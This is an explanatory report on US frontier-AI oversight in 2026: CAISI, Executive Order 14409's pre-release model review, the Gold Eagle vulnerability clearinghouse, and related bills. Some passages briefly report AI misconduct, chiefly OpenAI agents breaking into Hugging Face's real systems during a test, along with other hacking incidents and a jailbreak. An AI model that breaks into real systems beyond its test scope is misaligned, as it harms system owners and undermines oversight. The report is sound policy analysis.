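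There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, and a precise account of a model's hacking skills might show them which model to use. These reasons are much weaker for a comparison of mathematics scores, or for a flaw the developer fixed months ago. An administration worried about security could have delayed or edited the sensitive parts and published the rest.

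### Directors and money

CAISI also lost two directors, Collin Burns and Chris Fall, within about three months. Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April 2026 and left after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked at Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time.

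His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation in July. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that an official there said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became CAISI's acting head, and in November the centre still had no permanent director.

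By October the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

AP puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In July Transformer put it at about $15 million for the year, and the British budget at almost six times as much. Transformer's figure for the American centre is higher because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which is spread over two years. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

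Transformer noted that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models, listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Money may partly explain this difference, but CAISI may also have found flaws that the companies could not publish because the tests were classified.

In Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. It would also move CAISI out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and have it license the private auditors that frontier developers would need to hire. Neither bill had become law when Transformer described them in July.

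OpenAI also wanted a stronger CAISI. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead testing of the most advanced systems because no state has the necessary expertise and access. The company had offered much the same partnership in 2025, along with a request for relief from state laws. It may also prefer testers it knows to security officials who might delay its products. David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House on AI, worried about delays no matter who ran the tests.

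### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* credits the news to The Information, a technology news site. The three would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

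In November two former government officials told AP that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre, so the exact arrangement is uncertain.

Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the work. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, saw a wider move to treat model safety as a national security matter, decided in secret, at the expense of privacy and civil rights. Political interference is harder to detect under an informal arrangement, because there may be no written order for Congress or a journalist to request.

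Supporters of the closer link think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They can point out that an independent testing body may achieve little if officials make decisions without consulting it, and that CAISI had little influence from within the Commerce Department. When the government blocked Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026, CAISI appears to have tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer concluded that its evaluations had little effect on the decision. The White House also left CAISI off the list of participants in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse.

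The critics have the stronger evidence so far. While CAISI formally answered to the Commerce Department, White House officials had already removed a director, taken down an announcement and stopped the public reports. So its independence was limited even before the new arrangement, and the White House was willing to use its influence to restrict what the public learned. The promised benefits are less certain, because only Congress can raise the centre's regular budget, and senior officials may not act on a test result even if the centre has access to them.

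The centre may also face competition from private evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent evaluation firms to check their safety practices. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked AP what role government testing would play if the largest companies used their own evaluators. The government can offer classified knowledge that a private firm may lack, and it does not depend on the developer for income. But a company can limit what a private evaluator sees or end the work, and under voluntary agreements it can do much the same to the government.

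## Executive Order 14409: early government access to frontier models

CAISI was already testing unreleased models under voluntary agreements when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order created a second voluntary route, covering only the models' hacking ability. It gave the key decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect sensitive government networks.

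*Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials drafted the order largely because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that could identify major software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April but offered it only to selected organisations, so that they could strengthen their defences before similar models became common.

### The steps in section 3

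The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Defense Department through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security through CISA 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities", and decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model".
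2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the model during that time.
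4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to promote secure innovation and improve the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Section 3 also expressly rules out using these measures to create a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models. The order sets no consequence for a developer that declines to take part, or for a model whose benchmark score raises concern.

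Because the benchmark measures only hacking ability, a model could give useful advice on biological weapons, or be easy for outsiders to hijack, and still fall below the threshold. President Biden's 2023 order covered a wider range of dangers, and so do CAISI's agreements.

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that an intelligence agency makes the final decision on a model, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, since the agency must build the benchmark whether or not they cooperate. This is true of models already on the market, which the NSA can test like any other customer, but before release it will usually have only what the developer agrees to provide.

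### When the 30 days end

Under the order, the 30-day window ends when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which implies that the government is the first of them. Many summaries get this wrong. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) says the window ends with release "to the public", and Breaking Defense says "publication". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* has the correct wording. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) adds that the order envisages a limited release to those partners next, rather than an immediate public one.

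Suppose a developer plans to give a model to fifty banks on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 June. The government could get access to it from 30 January. If the access window were instead timed to end at public release, it would open on 2 May, two months after the banks had started using the model.

The thirty-day window is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply with the order. The order doesn't set a length for the partner stage or explain how the window works for a developer that skips this stage and releases to everyone at once.

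### An earlier proposal for disclosing dangerous capabilities

The order resembles a proposal from two years earlier. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted coordinated vulnerability disclosure to dangerous abilities in AI models, after interviewing 66 experts. The "finder" who notices such an ability could be the developer, a hired evaluator, a government laboratory or an independent researcher. The finder reports it to a coordinator, ideally inside the government, who judges how serious it is and passes the report to "defenders", meaning anyone who can reduce the harm. Defenders might include CISA for a hacking ability and companies that make DNA to order for a biological one.

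One of the paper's two worked examples closely resembles the later Mythos case. Partway through training, a developer discovers that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who alerts CISA. CISA checks the result and informs the National Security Council while the developer tightens security around the model. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws in critical systems and get them repaired. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, but achieves very little.

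This works only if attackers don't yet know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. The order depends on the same condition, which is one reason to let the government and selected partners get access first.

The two schemes differ in what the government receives. O'Brien and colleagues wanted reports, some of them mandatory, of specific abilities as early as the middle of training. Under the order, a developer may give the government a nearly finished model, and the government has to work out what the model can do. Their 2024 proposal also asked developers to set up a way for independent researchers to report dangerous abilities. Section 3 of the order has no such provision, and the order offers researchers no safe harbour.

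John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made the same comparison with vulnerability disclosure when the order came out. He told Insurance Journal that early access to a model "isn't directly actionable" in the way a traditional flaw report is, and asked what the government would do with it. On the 2024 paper's reasoning, it would find flaws and fix them. The order partly supports this through a clearinghouse for software flaws under section 2(d) and by calling for operators such as rural hospitals and community banks to get access to covered models where appropriate. But 30 days is short for that work, given that defenders had a year in the paper's example.

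### How the draft changed

The White House worked on the order's text with AI companies but held no public consultation. Anyone tracing who influenced the order has to rely on comparisons of drafts, public remarks and a good deal of anonymous briefing.

President Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes that version as allowing the government access for up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners, compared with 30 in the final order. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found only one other notable difference: the signed order added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom agencies must consult. Both versions ruled out mandatory licensing.

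Gold and Holmes (2026) report in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that Trump told journalists he "didn't like certain aspects" of the May draft and thought it "could've been a blocker". After the signing, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, posted that a 30-day window let companies take part "without delaying new model releases".

Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* relays a Washington Post article, based on three unnamed sources, which said that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had warned the president in telephone calls that the review system could slow AI development. Musk denied having changed the president's mind. enikos.gr's *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report on the same article, reports him as saying that he spoke to Trump only after the decision and did not know what the order contained. One of the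 Post's sources partly supported him, saying that Trump decided to postpone after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders, and spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg later that day.

Sacks seems to have changed his position late. According to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, he first indicated he could accept the draft, then raised objections late on Wednesday night and called the president the next morning. Accounts of who said what are less reliable. The Decoder attributes a remark that the draft was just something "doomers" wanted to a government official who spoke to Axios, while Lennett attributes it to Sacks.

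Two sources told CNN that some of the companies preferred a shorter window, such as 14 days. The Decoder, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the order.

The texts show that the White House cut the window by two-thirds after people in the industry objected, and Sacks's post shows that he cared about the change. This evidence makes industry influence likely but doesn't establish whose call mattered. Companies that wanted 14 days did not get them. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, considered the shorter window a minor win because the president had still signed "practically the same document."

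Industry may have won a much larger concession earlier. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* reports that the order would originally have required companies to share their models, and that officials later made sharing voluntary. Insurance Journal also mentions earlier deliberations about mandatory approval. Neither quotes a draft with such a requirement, so there is less evidence for this change than for the shorter window.

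### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. The White House chose not to release the framework. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish a document just because it was unclassified, the Croatian outlet tportal reports in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*.

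OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was working with considerably more companies. The three may not have known what the final version contained. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on 4 August that they and Meta had not yet seen the details ahead of a briefing that day. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

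People familiar with the plans told Politico that the reviews would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software, according to Semafor. If so, the reviews would cover fewer models than the order's definition does, since the definition depends on what a model can do, regardless of its price or its developer's nationality. A cheap model that was very good at hacking could escape review, and so could a Chinese one, although CAISI already tests some Chinese models after release.

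On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still secret and that companies did not have to publish test results or disclose whether they had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model. Outsiders have little way of knowing which developers are participating unless the developers say so.

### Arguments over secrecy

The case for classifying the benchmark is much the same as the case for keeping CAISI's hacking results secret. Secrecy also stops developers from training models to do well or badly on the tests. Semafor's Reed Albergotti writes that the government mainly gains a head start on new capabilities, which may be valuable for its own offensive and defensive cyber operations. He thinks it would want to keep that private anyway, though he concedes that nobody would accept secret safety tests for cars or medicines.

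These reasons apply much less to the framework. A company could learn how to submit a model, how long the review takes and who protects its trade secrets without learning anything about hacking. Withholding those rules also favours the companies that attended the briefings. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. Semafor pointed out that companies without a briefing would struggle to decide whether to opt in.

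Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, notes that developers can do little to challenge a designation when the evidence is classified and the order defines no standard for designation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The paper also found no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner, a status that could give one bank months of protection that its competitors lack.

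The Federation's remedy would keep the benchmark classified. Research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and government agencies would still make the final decisions. An extra assessor would use up some of the 30-day window, which the Federation considers manageable. But the centres it names work for the Defense Department, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

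### How voluntary the review is

Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the order was not really voluntary and expected officials to use it to gain more control over AI.

Sacks had made a similar argument against the May draft, according to Mint. He thought companies would feel obliged to seek clearance for fear of the consequences of releasing a model without it. He also worried that reviews would delay small updates and that a later administration could turn the system against the industry. Officials replied that minor updates would not need review and that the order would not bind a future president. The second reply only partly answers his concern, because a president who wanted to be stricter would still inherit a working benchmark and a habit of cooperation.

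Events soon gave Sacks's main point some support. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how officials asked Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report of a jailbreak in Fable 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. The administration then imposed export controls, and Anthropic removed both models worldwide because it could not block only foreign users. Later that month, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to organisations the White House had vetted.

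After June, a developer may not feel free to decline a review. But the government used export controls against Anthropic, not section 3, so abolishing the voluntary framework would have left that power in place. Clear published rules might make sudden interventions less likely. Dean Ball, the main author of the 2025 Action Plan, complained in June that the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". He was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in more predictable rules.

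In response to the order, Amodei proposed a legal requirement for third-party testing, after which governments could block high-risk releases. The tests would cover biological weapons, loss of control and self-improving AI as well as hacking. His proposal goes further than Anthropic's 2025 submission, which made mandatory testing conditional on evidence of critical risks.

### The White House accord

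Pressure for stronger controls grew in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems during a test. That month, a House bill proposed letting the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Pressure grew again in September, when Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident of its own. A review just before release does little to prevent accidents in a developer's own tests.

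Senior officials had been meeting almost daily to plan possible guardrails, according to the Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). One of the designs they considered was a self-regulatory organisation of frontier developers. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cites two people who had seen a draft order for it.

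On 29 September the White House instead announced a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which by then included his AI business. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign. The signatories agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Zuckerberg reportedly suggested the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

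If those reports and the Post's account of events in May are both accurate, Zuckerberg warned the president about government review and four months later wrote an industry-run alternative to it. The accord covers a gap in the order, since auditors and internal teams can watch what happens inside a company long before a model's release, but each company hires its own auditor.

The accord had few deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for controls meant to stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim" to have an independent board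 committee review compliance by then.

### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want Congress to make government review compulsory. Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September, and some reports say he introduced it then, but MeriTalk reports that it was formally introduced on 10 November. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations with the Defense Department and the NSA.

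| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Mandatory for covered models |
| Dangers examined | Hacking | Serious cyber threats and chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| What the developer provides | Access to the model | Access, plus information on training, safety tests and deployment plans |
| Timing | Before release to other trusted partners | Before first release, and again after a substantial modification |
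| Length of review | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension |
| Effect of a worrying result | None specified | Deployment generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations |
| If the government misses the deadline | No provision | The developer may deploy the model |

The last rule addresses a common objection to mandatory review, that a slow agency could hold back a product indefinitely. It would normally limit the wait to 60 days. But a dangerous model could then reach the public because the NSA had too few staff or received several models at once. A developer could also send incomplete information and let the time run out if the 60 days began before its submission was complete.

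Gottheimer thinks private evaluators can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He says in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

House leaders referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. It has little time to pass, because unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In November, Gottheimer was already discussing priorities for the next Congress.

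## Gold Eagle: a US clearinghouse for flaws found by AI

Executive Order 14409 also required the Treasury, in section 2(d), to set up a clearinghouse for flaws that advanced models find in ordinary software. Its role is to collect reports of these flaws in one place, check them and pass them to people who can fix them. The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July 2026 under the name Gold Eagle.

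### Mythos and the growing number of reports

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the main reason for Gold Eagle, and it also prompted much of the rest of the order. CPO Magazine's *New White House AI Platform to Foster Public-Private Coordination on Security Vulnerabilities* says that private tests showed Mythos could find many kinds of vulnerability far faster than people can. Anthropic gave the model a limited release through a programme called Project Glasswing, and large banks were among the first companies to use it. CPO Magazine also mentions reports that the NSA and CISA were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in government code and networks, although Anthropic was on a federal blacklist at the time.

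The public CVE catalogue gives some idea of the volume. IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* reports more than 67,000 new entries in 2026 by mid-September, or about 260 a day, and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. Experts told IT Pro that AI-assisted research was driving the increase, though AI did not find all of these flaws. In May, American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* warned that AI tools were overwhelming the catalogue and lowering the quality of its data.

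Early on, many AI-written reports described flaws that did not exist. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that concern about such reports was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had learned to use Mythos and similar models better. If he is right, the number of correct reports is now the harder problem.

### Which agencies run it

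The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse and required it to consult the National Cyber Director, the Defense Department (through the director of the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA). The clearinghouse would coordinate scanning so that several teams did not search the same code, and would find and validate flaws itself. It would also decide which repairs were most urgent and help distribute the patches.

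The deadline fell on 2 July, 12 days before the announcement, though an administration spokesperson said agencies had started work in June. The White House (2026) said at launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not yet specified who would manage daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. In an August fact sheet, CISA said it was helping to run the clearinghouse.

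Participation is voluntary, so no company has to report a flaw to Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle also cannot order a supplier to write a patch or a power company to install one. The White House did not name the companies taking part, but Anthropic and WaterISAC, an information-sharing centre for water utilities, have said they would. WaterISAC tells its members in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that they can also apply by email to join directly.

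### One report, from discovery to patch

Suppose a bank scans its systems with an AI model and finds a flaw in an open-source library. The bank sends a report to Gold Eagle, which checks that the flaw is real and compares the report with others. If an electricity company using the same model reported the same flaw a day earlier, Gold Eagle removes the duplicate so that the library's maintainers have only one report to read.

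If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it starts a case in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform where finders, suppliers and coordinators can work on a flaw together. CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, introduced VINCE in 2020 to replace an email-based process, though some coverage of Gold Eagle's launch, including CPO Magazine's, described it as new.

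The coordinators need enough detail to judge the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* asks people who report directly for the product and version, a technical description, the conditions an attacker would need, any tools the finder used and, if possible, a proof of concept. Finders can use a pseudonym, but the centre gives their contact details to suppliers unless the finder objects.

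CISA and CERT/CC rank cases by urgency, using a shared method that does not produce a numerical score. They notify the library's maintainers, who write and test a patch. CISA aims for joint publication after that. Gold Eagle is supposed to speed up the last stage by sending validated information to suppliers, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, but the bank and the electricity company still have to install the patch themselves.

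Accounts differ on whether Gold Eagle or VINCE handles the first step, but in both, automated sorting comes before human coordination. In CISA's August announcement, as summarised by ExecutiveGov, Gold Eagle checks reports before they become VINCE cases. Cybersecurity Dive reported a few days later that VINCE would take in the reports, and an editor at the Software Engineering Institute told the publication that VINCE would use AI to analyse and rank them.

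Most of the later stages existed before Gold Eagle, and CISA has told people to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure. Gold Eagle adds a way to handle large batches of AI-generated reports, and it brings the Treasury and the Defense Department into a process that CISA and CERT/CC had run. It could also help small operators. Bob Costello, a former CISA official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that local governments may lack the resources to find and respond to new flaws on their own.

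### Whether repairs can keep up

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks Gold Eagle "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck". He told CPO Magazine that security teams already had more flaws to fix than they could handle, and that better coordination does not create engineers or the maintenance time to install fixes. His best evidence is CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Federal agencies must fix its more than 1,600 entries by set deadlines, but audits keep finding agencies that have missed them. CISA had already identified these flaws as urgent, so more work on prioritizing them would not have helped much.

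Speed matters more now that, according to Cybersecurity Dive, attackers can use AI to write working attacks within minutes of a flaw's discovery. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits.

Many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software already cannot keep up with repairs. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, says Gold Eagle would turn "AI noise into defensive signal" if it removed false and duplicate reports before they reached maintainers and sent fixes to everyone affected. Maintainers would spend less time reading reports, but somebody would still have to write the patches. Experts in the programme could help with that, or tell people about patches that users have already made for old versions. The White House said Gold Eagle relies on the government's existing authorities and resources, which suggests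 that it will not bring maintainers new money.

Officials have mostly responded by arguing for better priorities. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Nick Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization". CISA has also told federal civilian agencies to concentrate on flaws that pose a demonstrable risk, and has recommended that organisations automate the ranking of flaws where they can. This advice is sensible for a hospital with a thousand uninstalled patches, most of which may never matter to it, but less useful to a volunteer who maintains a library with twenty serious flaws.

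The government may also be well placed to rank the flaws. It knows which industries criminals and hostile states are targeting, and could use that to tell developers what to fix first. Lorenc said that telling people what action to take is "a really important role for the government".

He doubted that many people would report to Gold Eagle first, though, since most finders go straight to the supplier or maintainer. Moussouris similarly said that the government can coordinate scanning only among those who join, and that researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like. She thought a more realistic aim was to stop federal agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

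Private groups have also set up schemes. IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell, the Linux Foundation created Akrites, and Chainguard started Athena with partners that include Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase. California announced a state programme in August. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, said the private sector was doing well and the government did not need to step in. He would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had already made responsible for this kind of coordination.

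CISA says Gold Eagle will supplement private efforts rather than replace them. That should reassure companies with their own schemes, but it does not explain why the government needed a new clearinghouse instead of more staff for the old programme. Moussouris said CERT/CC had too few analysts for a project of this size and warned that, without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review.

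### A central store of unpatched flaws

A database of serious flaws that nobody has fixed yet would be very useful to an attacker. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack more than a thousand separate software projects "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The danger grows with the repair backlog, because attackers can exploit a stolen flaw until it is patched.

The database has a different host than it did at launch. In July, a law firm's analysis on Mondaq described Gold Eagle's reliance on the Software Engineering Institute as reassuring. The institute is a federally funded research centre, and such centres must act independently and avoid conflicts of interest, partly so that companies can trust them with sensitive information. But on 17 September CISA launched VINCE-NT, its own replacement for the existing VINCE system. *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated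 vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) reports that CISA now hosts and manages the system itself. After 17 November, anyone who wanted CISA to act on a report had to submit it through VINCE-NT, although CERT/CC kept the older VINCE open.

Cases from Gold Eagle presumably now go to VINCE-NT too. If so, companies that relied on the university centre as custodian are now trusting CISA directly.

CISA describes the new platform as more secure, and says clearer forms make reporting easier and safer. Its own recent record is mixed. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that a researcher found keys to CISA's cloud systems in a public code repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem on 15 May, when a reporter asked about it. The agency admitted that its reporting channels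 "were not well defined" and that it had to write a response plan during the incident. The incident reflects CISA's habits more than the security of VINCE-NT. The researcher praised the agency for publishing what went wrong.

In November an intruder got into some systems at FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, according to CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*. The intrusion has no known link to Gold Eagle.

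The change of platform also moves more of the work to CISA, which was already short of staff. In October, its head of vulnerability response, Lindsey Cerkovnik, was preparing to leave after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

### Intelligence agencies and trust

The order gives the NSA a consulting role in the clearinghouse. Because the NSA does both spying and cyber defense, a company might reasonably wonder whether the unpatched flaws it reports would reach people who want to keep them unpatched for use in spying.

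CISA already exempts coordinated disclosures from the government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and that exemption should cover a Gold Eagle report once it becomes a disclosure case. It is less clear what happens to reports that do not become cases. CISA says its programme will continue under established disclosure standards, which helps but does not settle this. A short public rule against keeping any report to Gold Eagle for intelligence use would settle it.

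The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026), published a month before the launch, objects to state-run clearinghouses in general. It warns of "national security groupthink" and of officials using their role in coordinating scans to inspect companies' algorithms and model weights. It prefers decentralised disclosure under widely accepted norms, and cites Project Glasswing as a successful example. Glasswing does show that a company can get a powerful model to defenders without a government clearinghouse. But Anthropic chose who received it, so a small water utility might do better with a public body that has a duty to consider such utilities. Also, according to published descriptions, Gold Eagle asks for flaw reports, not model weights.

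Moussouris had a different worry about trust. Researchers, maintainers and suppliers have worked with CERT/CC for decades and have relationships with CISA, but the Treasury "has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". The banks' early experience with Mythos is a reason to involve the Treasury, but a weaker reason to put it in charge of flaws in hospital equipment or water pumps.

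### The 2015 information-sharing law

Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate. A bank that reports a serious flaw in its own systems creates a record that it knew about the flaw. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that submitting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lawyers call "CISA 2015" although it is separate from the agency CISA. According to another law firm's article on Mondaq, the law protects companies from liability when they monitor networks or share cyber threat information and defensive measures, such as fixes, with the government or each other. It also protects them from antitrust claims over that cooperation, keeps the information confidential and limits its use in regulatory enforcement.

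Companies cannot be certain that all their dealings with Gold Eagle qualify for legal protection. The law firm advises those in doubt to consult a lawyer and suggests that the terms of participation could also protect them. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO Media & Research that the government had given little detail on protections for companies that report flaws voluntarily. He thought companies would be especially reluctant to report a flaw with no fix, and he wanted the law amended to protect those that come forward.

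The Act has also lapsed twice, and Congress revived it each time, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress passed it in December 2015 with an expiry date of 30 September 2025, and has since kept it going with short extensions. When Gold Eagle launched, the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

Congress renewed the cyber information-sharing law for only about ten weeks. A stopgap funding law moved its expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). President Trump signed the funding law on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*.

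A longer renewal has wide support. The House passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to be able to share threat information in real time. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations urged Congress in November to keep that provision. The obstacles have little to do with flaw reports. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's defence bill in July, and their leader cited military action involving Iran and the bill's overall cost. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

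On 23 November the Act had 18 days left and no long-term renewal. That makes it hard for a company to plan regular reports to Gold Eagle, because its lawyers cannot say whether the same protection will exist in January.

### What Gold Eagle had achieved by late 2026

By late November 2026 there were no public figures for how many reports Gold Eagle had received, how many described real flaws, or how many had led to a patch. The White House's claim in July that Gold Eagle could receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before" therefore remains untested.

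Moussouris recommended in August that the government record a baseline straight away and publish success stories, or "nobody will ever know if this helped". The most useful measure would be how long it takes for a reported flaw to be patched and then for the patch to be installed, compared with the times for similar flaws that went through VINCE alone. A count of reports would be easier to publish but could mislead, because it would rise as AI models improved even if repairs became slower.

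## The United Kingdom

Britain's national AI plan came out on 13 January 2025, six months before the American one. The technology secretary commissioned it from an outside adviser, Matt Clifford. Most of its 50 recommendations are about growth through data centres, skills, and the use of AI in business and public services. Recommendation 23 covers testing frontier models.

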